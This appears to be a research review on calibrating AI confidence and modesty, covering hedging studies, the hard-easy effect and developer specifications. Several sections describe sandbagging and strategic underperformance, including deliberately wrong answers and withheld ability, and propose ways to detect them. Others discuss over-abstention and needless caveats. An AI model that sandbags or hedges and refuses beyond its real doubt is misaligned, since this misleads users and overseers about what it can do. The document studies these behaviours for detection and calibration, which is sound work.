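*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) draws a similar distinction between incentive contracts and training. A contract rewards an agent without changing its preferences. Training prescribes actions in some situations in the hope of changing the agent's preferences so that it acts well in others. In the paper's economic model, the best training usually overcorrects in the situations it covers.

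Applied to confidence, this gives developers a reason to train for too much modesty on purpose. As an invented example, suppose a model overstates its confidence by 20 points, and training moves its general tendency halfway toward what it practices. Practicing honest reports would leave it 10 points too high on new questions. Practicing reports that are 20 points too low would make it accurate on new questions but underconfident on questions that resemble its training. Gao and Wolitzky did not test language models. They also find that a more pessimistic developer may do better to undercorrect or not train at all.

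A model may not have a reason to keep its future targets low, either. The ratchet effect applies to a manager who will still be there next year, while training usually scores each episode separately. The group average in GRPO rises as a model improves, but this doesn't create a ratchet, because a better answer still scores higher than a worse one. An easier target would matter only to a model that cared about later episodes or its deployment. A model also gains nothing by saving effort, unless training penalizes long answers or otherwise penalizes effort.

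The models of human behavior also assume that people know their own ability. Language models' estimates of their own ability are often inaccurate, as the coding forecasts in Barkan and colleagues' experiments showed. This inaccuracy can prevent strategic modesty, but it can also hide it. If a model's internal estimate of its success rate is 90%, but it reports 75% and its true rate is 70%, the report understates the internal estimate but still looks slightly overconfident.

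Developers have more access to a model than an employer has to a manager. They can run the same model thousands of times, train it further and examine its internal activations. This makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do, although developers may still miss a hidden ability.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to use humble wording or adopt a humble character and then measured whether it withheld ability. Che and colleagues came closest when they forced their silent models to answer, but they had rewarded abstention rather than humble language, and their control runs suggest that the silence was a habit. Mahmoud and colleagues rewarded disclaimers, among many other things, but didn't test whether the trained model could still have given better answers.

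The experiment would need a second model trained the same way but without the reward for humility. Otherwise, a lower score after training could just mean that the model had lost the ability being tested. To detect strategic modesty in particular, researchers would also have to vary the model's incentive to score low.

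## Telling underconfidence, inability and withheld ability apart

A model may seem limited because it understates its confidence, lacks the ability, or has the ability but doesn't use it. Most single results fit more than one of these explanations, so researchers need several measurements to tell them apart. The most common false alarm is underconfidence on easy questions, which can appear without any training for humility.

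### Why models look underconfident on easy questions

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time. However, ten of the 11 were underconfident on the two easiest sets of questions, which covered school science and reading comprehension.

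The researchers also built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty of a single task. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%.

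Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Random error in the reported numbers is enough to produce it. Suppose a model faces 100 easy questions, each with a 90% chance of a right answer, and 100 hard ones, each with a 50% chance. It reports the true chance three quarters of the time and mixes up the two kinds of question the rest of the time. Its reported confidence then averages 80% on the easy questions, which is too low, and 60% on the hard ones, which is too high.

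| Group of answers | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Hard questions | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Answers stated at 90% | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Answers stated at 50% | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

The model has no overall bias, because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%. Yet it looks underconfident on easy questions, and when the same answers are sorted by stated confidence, its high numbers are too high. Erev et al. (1994), in *SIMULTANEOUS OVERCONFIDENCE AND UNDERCONFIDENCE*, used this point to reconcile conflicting findings from two groups of psychologists. Those who sorted judgments by the true probability mostly found underconfidence, while those who sorted them by stated confidence mostly found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both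 results from the same data, then reproduced them by modeling people's reports as true judgments plus random error.

The ends of the scale add to the effect. If the true chance is 95% and a model's reports miss by 20 points equally often in each direction, it will state 75% half the time and 100% the other half, because it can't go higher. Its average is then 87.5%, below the true 95%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed studies of people answering general knowledge questions in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared after they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck.

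Luck matters because accuracy appears twice in the comparison, once as the measure of difficulty and once in the gap itself. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on every question and always says 80%. On a short test where it happens to get 90% right, it looks 10 points underconfident, and on one where it gets 70% right, it looks 10 points overconfident. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, expressed this as

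cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d),

where d is accuracy on a test and f is average confidence. The result is negative, which means a hard-easy effect, whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Merkle showed that this holds in almost all realistic situations, even for someone perfectly calibrated on every question, so the effect can't identify its own cause.

Luck can't explain why the models' confidence responded too little to difficulty in LifeEval, because Michael and colleagues calculated the true chances from life tables. The weakness was much smaller in the five reasoning models, whose stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Some of the models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the pattern remained in answers that showed no sign of this.

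### Confidence and accuracy at each level of difficulty

Noise can make a model look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, while a humility bonus should lower its confidence at every level of difficulty. If a bonus took 10 points off every report in the example above, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be −20 points on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones. The best evidence of trained underconfidence would therefore be that confidence minus accuracy is lower at every level of difficulty than it is for a copy of the model trained without the bonus. To prevent luck from distorting the comparison, researchers can use one set of attempts to sort the questions by difficulty and another to measure accuracy.

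Comparing two models that are equally accurate on the same questions also helps. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 83 of 86 law school logic questions right. Gemini's average confidence was 98% and o3's was 82%, a difference that the difficulty of the questions can't explain. o3 was also 22 points underconfident on the reading questions, but it was almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval, so its confidence wasn't uniformly too low. It may avoid giving confidence ratings near the top of the scale.

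The more recent *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models could match three written answers to their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but stated an average confidence of 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time and stated an average of 87%. Three of the other models did about as well as guessing, with average confidence between 73% and 88%.

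Fable 5's 36 sessions all used the same three answers, so its apparently strong underconfidence may come from the choice of puzzle. A model that could solve two thirds of such puzzles would probably solve some almost every time and fail others almost every time. It could then reasonably state 67% confidence, but would look underconfident in a study of one puzzle that it happened to solve. Testing this would take many different puzzles.

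### Requiring an answer

If a model scores well when it has to answer questions it had declined, as the silent models of Che and colleagues did, it was probably abstaining too often.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar split between knowledge and willingness to answer. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer under prompts that required at least a 50% or a 90% chance of being right. When the prompt required 75%, which the training examples had not included, the model answered about 1% of questions. It declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 75% of answering correctly. The model had kept its knowledge, since its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than before training when the prompt told it never to abstain. Whether it answered also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your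 reply to a few words" to the 75% prompt raised the share of questions it answered to over 93%.

A low score when a model must answer is harder to interpret. It often means inability. Moon's 12 main test models, all small and open, got only 35% to 61% of questions right when they had to answer, so many of their abstentions were justified. But a sandbagging model could also give wrong answers deliberately. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score well below the 25% expected from guessing would suggest that the model recognizes the right answers and avoids them, although a test full of common misconceptions could produce the same score.

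### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model that gives the same right answer 20 times probably knows it, whatever confidence it states. Answers that vary suggest guessing. A model that repeats the same wrong answer is harder to diagnose, because it may hold a false belief or may be failing on purpose.

The usual measure of agreement can't distinguish a firm true belief from a firm false one. It compares the entropy (H) of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, with the highest value possible for M options:

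consistency = 1 − H / log M.

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong, so consistency has to be read together with accuracy.

### Changing the stated payoffs

A model that underperforms because it benefits from doing so should improve when the benefit is removed. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same questions with different stated consequences, for example that a high score will lead to harder tasks or that the score will have no effect. If accuracy is reliably higher when the model is told the score will have no effect, the model had ability that it didn't use in the other condition. Inability or simple underconfidence alone should not cause this difference.

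Most of the available evidence concerns penalties for wrong answers, and many models barely respond to those. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used a test called *RiskEval*, in which the penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on very hard expert questions. But when the penalty was 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence, because it kept answering when it should have declined.

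Wording can affect how often a model abstains much more than the payoff does. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to a prompt that required a 75% chance of being right, the average abstention rate of the 12 models rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Without it, the stricter requirement made the models abstain slightly less often, when it should have made them abstain more. A researcher who changed the payoff and the wording together could easily mistake a response to the wording for strategy.

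If a model's behavior doesn't change with the payoffs, that doesn't rule out strategy either, because the model may be unable to work out what the payoffs imply. Moon tested this by stating the probability that an answer was right and asking the model whether to give that answer under a particular requirement. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the requirement and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge the probability themselves, even their abstention rates hardly changed with the requirement.

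### Changing the label and the timing

Researchers can tell modesty from a strict standard by having a model rate the same work under different labels. A modest model would rate the work lower when it is labeled as the model's own, while a strict one would give it the same rating under either label.

Most results so far show models favoring their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers placed in their own replies, by between 1.5 percentage points (Llama 3.1 70B) and 35 (Qwen3 30B). The difference averaged 27 points when models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high" instead of stating a percentage. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rated their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to other models. A model trained to be humble might still show a small bias in its own favor, so researchers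 should compare it with the same model before that training.

When a model rates itself matters because it has less information before it does the work. Moon asked for a rating before answering of whether the model knew the answer, and a rating afterward of whether its answer was right. The OLMo model trained to abstain, which decided before answering, chose which questions to answer almost as well as a rule based on the earlier rating, but worse than a rule based on the later one. So a poor forecast followed by an accurate rating may only mean that seeing the answer helped.

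Forecasts and ratings are also subject to the hard-easy effect. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people underestimate their own performance on easy tasks and overestimate it on hard ones. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that extremely good performance leaves much more room for underestimation than for overestimation. A low forecast before an easy task is therefore weak evidence of strategic modesty. The evidence would be stronger if the model lowered its forecast only when told that its next target would depend on that forecast.

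### Reading the measurements together

The table shows the result each explanation predicts if it alone applies. These predictions follow from the definitions and arguments above, and no one has tested them all on a single model.

| Measurement | Noisy confidence | Underconfidence | Inability | Over-abstention | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | Negative on easy questions, positive on hard ones | Lower than in a comparison model at every level | Near zero if the model knows its limits, positive if not | Can be near zero on the questions it answers | Can be near zero if it states low confidence in its wrong answers |
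| Accuracy when an answer is required | Unchanged | Unchanged | Low | High on many declined questions | Low, sometimes below chance |
| Repeated answers | Agree on what it knows | Agree on what it knows | Scattered, or the same mistake | Agree on the right answer once required | Wrong, with occasional right answers |
| Payoff for a low showing removed | No change | No change | No gain in accuracy | Little change if it is a habit | Accuracy rises |
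| Own work compared with the same work labeled as another's | Same rating | Lower rating for its own, if the modesty concerns itself | Same rating | No clear prediction | Depends on what pays |
| Rating before and after the task | Too low on easy tasks, too high on hard ones | Too low both times | Low and accurate, if it knows its limits | May be low before, accurate after a required answer | Low forecast, then a low score |

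It takes several rows to identify most of these. A model with low accuracy and matching low confidence could lack the ability or be sandbagging, and only the payoff row clearly separates the two. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. It might be underconfident, decline too many questions and be unable to answer some of the rest.

### What a confidence report measures

Recent experiments suggest that stated confidence only partly reflects the information a model has about itself, which complicates these tests.

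Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics outside the training set. But what the models learned depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, where the two were very similar, predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the figures were 0.81 and 0.94.

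On unfamiliar topics, the models mainly predicted how concentrated their answers would be. They gave high predictions to many questions that they consistently got wrong, and slightly low ones to questions that they got right only some of the time. The second error is mild underconfidence unrelated to modesty. The result also limits the use of internal confidence as evidence of withheld ability, because a model that answers wrongly despite a high internal signal may firmly believe its answer. Yax and colleagues used a probe to read the trained predictions and didn't let the models reason first, so larger reasoning models may differ.

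Stated confidence is also closely tied to whether a model will commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers showed no such gap.

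If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict its abstentions very well even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer probabilities. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness, at 0.49. In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for correctness.

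A model's stated confidence and its tendency to abstain seem to share an internal state. A model that assigns its answer a high probability but states a low confidence may therefore be less ready to commit to the answer, rather than hiding a better estimate of its chances. Rewarding low confidence numbers could also make a model abstain more, but Kumaran didn't train models to test this.

Asking models about their general habits works even less well. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about behavior such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and its answers were highly consistent. People then rated samples of the models' actual responses. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the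 human ratings was 0.09.

Models' self-descriptions of guardedness, meaning caution and refusal of ambiguous requests, had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings, although those ratings were the most reliable of the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest, at 0.40, for verbosity, which includes disclaimers and offers of further help. The individual correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 models, but their average is low enough that a model's own account of its caution is poor evidence of how it behaves. Using an AI judge may not correct this. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with the user had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's.

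### What a response to payoffs leaves open

If a model does better once low scores are no longer rewarded, it had ability that it wasn't using, and the incentive affected its performance. That doesn't establish a hidden aim, since habit, a wish to please the grader or concern for later consequences could all produce the same change. The model may also take a prompt's statement about rewards as a request and adjust its behavior to comply.

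In Moon's trained models, a habit can look like a response to incentives. The version trained on requirements of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% when the prompt required 30%, so it responded to the number without following the rule. Another version, trained on four different requirements, answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Moon had trained this pattern directly, so it doesn't by itself show that the model was weighing the payoffs. Asking for a short reply was again enough to make the model answer 93% of the questions.

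## What well-calibrated modesty would look like

The tests in the previous section compare a model's confidence with its results, on the assumption that the two should match. Some philosophers define modesty as thinking a little less of oneself than the facts support, but training a model to be modest in that sense would teach it to misjudge itself. Anthropic and OpenAI instead ask their models to express as much doubt as they have, where it matters to the user. This is harder in words than in numbers, because people interpret "probably" differently and sometimes ignore it.

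### What philosophers mean by modesty

Julia Driver argued in *The Virtues of Ignorance* (1989) that modest people underestimate their own worth, at least slightly. The mistake has to be sincere. Someone who knows how good they are and plays it down has only false modesty. Driver's account explains why "I am modest" sounds odd, since a person who knew they were underestimating themselves would no longer be doing so. She thinks modesty is still worth having because it reduces envy and rivalry.

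Owen Flanagan replied in 1990 that modest people only need to avoid overestimating themselves. A chess player who knows she is the best in her club can be modest if she doesn't exaggerate how good she is. Another critic, G. F. Schueler, defines modesty as caring little about impressing others, which is also compatible with an accurate view of oneself.

Whitcomb, Battaly, Baehr and Howard-Snyder (2017) describe intellectual humility as owning one's limitations. A humble person notices the gaps in what they know, admits them when it matters, and tries to fix them or work around them. This doesn't require underrating one's strengths, and inventing a limitation wouldn't count as humility because there would be no real limitation to own.

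In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis called a method of forming estimates "immodest" if, judged by its own estimates, no rival method is more accurate. Under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, every honest probability is immodest in this sense, because any other report has a worse expected score.

A model that honestly gives itself a 10% chance of being right is also immodest in Lewis's sense, so immodesty has little to do with boasting. It doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If a model is right 90% of the time but its own estimate is 80%, then by that estimate it should report 80%, for an expected Brier score of 0.16, rather than 90%, for a slightly worse 0.17.

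A humility bonus breaks this property. With b at 0.2, the best report is 10 points below whatever the model believes. If the model then came to believe the lower number, the best report would drop another 10 points, and so on down to zero. Zero is the only belief the model could report honestly without giving up expected reward.

The table applies the four standards to a model that is right 90% of the time.

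| Standard | What the model would report | What a reward for it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating oneself (Driver) | Sincerely, a little less than 90% | Reward error every time |
| Not overestimating oneself (Flanagan) | 90% or anything lower | Permit understatement without favoring it |
| Owning limitations (Whitcomb and co-authors) | 90%, and which answers are doubtful | Reward accuracy, if the grader checks that the limitations are real |
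| Immodesty (Lewis) | Whatever probability it holds | Reward honest reports, and better scores for more accurate beliefs |

Only Driver's standard requires an error. She accepts the error because modesty reduces envy, but that reason applies only weakly to a model people consult for information, since they are unlikely to envy it. Her distinction between real and false modesty is still useful. If a humility bonus lowers the number a model states but not its internal estimate, this resembles false modesty. If the internal estimate falls too, the model is modest in Driver's sense. Users get the same wrong number in both cases, but a developer may find the first easier to repair because the model still has the better estimate.

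### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the company uses in training, sets two separate requirements for confidence. A calibrated Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", and it should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning. A model that sincerely reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time meets the first requirement but fails the second.

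Anthropic also lists forms of excessive caution as faults, including "wishy-washy" responses and caveats that aren't necessary or useful. It calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so, though it may keep its reasons private. It may openly decline a task, but it shouldn't sandbag by giving a weaker answer while implying that this is its best.

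In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible results of answering a question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI treats a needless hedge as a minor issue. In one of its examples, the model correctly recalls a widely published code but adds "If I remember correctly". OpenAI treats it as a violation to leave out a warning when doubt is high, or to answer a hard mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me."

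The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. Suppose a right answer earns 4 points if confident and 3 if hedged, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 2 points if hedged and 6 if confident. If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer earns 10p − 6 on average and a hedged one earns 5p − 2. The model should abstain when p is below 40%, hedge between 40% and 80%, and answer confidently above that. If a confident wrong answer loses only 2.5 points, the order of the five results stays the same, but hedging is never the best choice. A developer who turned the ranking into a reward would have to choose the gaps between the scores as carefully as their order.

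OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more explicit about its doubt when the stakes are high. It can put a qualifier next to the uncertain part of an answer or explain the doubt at the end, and by default it should use ordinary words instead of percentages.

The Model Spec also permits a kind of false modesty in exceptional cases. If even a refusal would reveal dangerous or explicitly confidential information, the model should answer as though it didn't know. In OpenAI's example, a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon by describing its steps, and the model should reply that it isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare, and prefers an open refusal to a misleading omission. But a model trained on many examples like this could learn that claiming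 ignorance is acceptable more generally, so developers would need to check whether the behavior spreads.

These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes also say that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", so the company was trying to correct errors in both directions. All of this describes intended behavior and doesn't show that the models achieve it. By Anthropic's own account, Claude Mythos 5.1 has stated guesses as facts.

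### Teaching a model to choose the right hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains models to match their wording to their uncertainty. The method measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly, and it doesn't require anyone to mark the answers right or wrong.

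1. Sample ten answers to the same question, without favoring the most probable ones.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in preparing their training data, because at least 98% of the short answers contained only one claim.
3. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
4. Convert that share into a phrase, using a scale based on research into how people understand such phrases.
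5. Rewrite the answer to include the phrase.

Suppose seven of ten answers name one director for a film, and the other three each name someone different. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, which the scale converts to "likely". Each of the other three agrees with none, or 0%, which the scale converts to "impossible". The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers so that it could hedge suitably in a single reply, without sampling ten.

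The table shows the results for OLMo2 13B, which was trained only on questions from PopQA. A faithfulness score of 1 means the model's wording matches how consistently it gives an answer, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

| Test questions | Faithfulness, original model | Faithfulness, asked to hedge | Faithfulness, after training | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
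| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

The hedges became much more informative about the model's consistency, though accuracy fell slightly. The model also became underconfident on some questions. On PopQA, 94 of the 932 answers became less faithful, and the largest drops were on questions that the model answered consistently but now hedged too much.

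A faithful hedge doesn't always make a useful answer. The trained model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on about 54% of the PopQA questions. When a user asked who had directed a particular film, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it, where "I don't know" would have been clearer. Eikema and colleagues also point out that the method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If all ten samples contain the same false answer, the model learns to call it "certain". They tested only short factual questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long answers with many claims.

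Checking hedges against the facts requires converting words into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 hedged sentences and asked people to rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small network to predict these ratings and used it to score how confident models' answers to factual questions sounded.

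Without special instructions, the models expressed almost as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped some models a great deal. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. But GPT-5's ECE stayed at 0.47, and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, so part of the improvement may come from models declining more questions.

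Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked, using variation between its answers to measure doubt. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while asking the original model to hedge gave 0.66. Training can therefore make hedging a useful default, though its usefulness depends on the questions.

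A model may also need to describe how certain a probability is. A 70% chance of flooding based on a thousand past cases is more certain than one based on fifty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities clustered tightly or loosely around some value. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

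GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly used phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the data. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

The test may make this look more like blanket hedging than it is. It lowers a model's score for leaving any of the seven phrases unused. Under one version of the penalty, a model that used only two phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36. The forecasts also covered a fairly narrow range. The formula behind them implies that even the least certain had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might never call one "completely uncertain". When the researchers measured certainty by the forecasts' variance instead, GPT-5.4's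 score rose to 0.57. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' caution may be appropriate restraint.

### How readers respond to hedges

Even a well-chosen hedge is useful only if it affects what the reader does. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this with bilingual people who answered difficult geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

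People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is..." even more than on emphatic ones. So leaving out a hedge can lead people to trust a model too much, even if the model doesn't claim certainty. Hedges reduced reliance, but less in some languages than in others. People who used both English and Japanese relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, where speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" even when they have little doubt.

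Rathi and colleagues combined these results with a separate test of how often models were wrong when they used emphatic wording. The last column is the product of the first two and estimates how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded emphatically.

| Language | Readers relied on emphatic answers | GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on wrong emphatic answers |
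|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this didn't make Japanese readers safer. The estimates are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers had prompted it to state its certainty. But the difference in how people read hedges doesn't depend on the model, so it would affect newer models too.

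These results suggest why hedging too little and hedging too much both cause trouble. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, to a reader who accepts plain answers and checks hedged ones. If the model never hedges, the reader accepts all 20 errors. If it hedges everything, the reader must check all 100 answers. Most people would soon stop checking, and then they would either accept the 20 errors or give up on the model and lose the 80 right answers. If the model instead hedges 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, the reader checks 24 answers and accepts only 4 errors.

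None of the studies above tested how people react to a model that hedges everything. The Japanese results are the closest evidence that readers discount hedges when hedges are common. Tao and colleagues cite other experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy, so hedging doesn't have to drive users away.

### One answer written three ways

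Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with acetaminophen while also using a particular cold medicine. The model is 98% sure that most adults can take the two painkillers together, but only 60% sure that this cold medicine contains no acetaminophen. If it does, the person could accidentally take a double dose and damage their liver.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Yes. Most adults can take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together, and your cold medicine doesn't contain acetaminophen." |
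| Blanket humility | "I'm only an AI and I may be wrong, but it might be possible to take these together, and your cold medicine may not contain acetaminophen. Please consult a professional." |
| Doubt attached to the uncertain claim | "Most adults can take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together. But I'm not sure whether your cold medicine already contains acetaminophen, so check the active ingredients on the label first. Too much can damage your liver." |

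The first version hides the one fact the user needs to check. The second expresses equal doubt about both claims, so it doesn't direct the user to the label. A checklist that gives credit for any disclaimer can also reward this kind of answer. The third states one claim plainly, expresses doubt about the other, and gives the user a way to resolve that doubt in a few seconds.

A single confidence number for the whole answer wouldn't do this. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. A model that reported "59% sure" would be calibrated, but the user might doubt that the painkillers are safe together and overlook the cold medicine. Training a model to write the third version would require checking each claim separately, a step Eikema and colleagues could skip for short answers.

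### Caution in the action, honesty in the number

One can reasonably argue for making a model sound less sure than it is when errors could do serious harm. A false reassurance about a medicine can do far more harm than an unnecessary trip to the pharmacist. People also tend to rely too much on AI answers, so when a model honestly reports 90% confidence, some readers may take the answer as certain. A developer might train the model to say 70% instead to offset this.

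The objection to understating confidence as a precaution is that people use the same probability for different decisions. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a mushroom in a photograph is edible. Nobody should eat the mushroom on that basis, because even a 1% chance of poisoning is too high, but 90% is good enough for labeling the picture in a photo album. If the model reported 40% to discourage people from eating the mushroom, someone labeling the album would wrongly reject a label that was probably right. An honest report with a warning, such as "probably edible, but don't eat it without an expert's identification", works for both uses.

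The same applies when the model acts on its own. An agent that is 90% sure a command will delete only test files should report 90% and still ask for permission if a mistake would be irreversible. Its developer can require higher confidence for dangerous commands without changing the estimate. Lowering the estimate as well would count the same risk twice and make it harder to check whether the agent's estimates are accurate.

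Some reductions in confidence are justified but aren't a form of modesty. If tests show that a model is right only 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence about rare diseases, it should state 80% on those questions. That correction makes its stated confidence more accurate, and further testing can show when it is no longer needed.

The objection is weaker for words than for numbers, because a reader can't tell what probability the model means by "probably". Tao and colleagues note that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. A model may therefore need a stronger hedge in Japanese than in English to convey the same chance of error. A phrase that leaves the reader with the right probability is still honest, even if its literal translation sounds more doubtful. When the stakes are high and the wording could mislead, the model can add a number.
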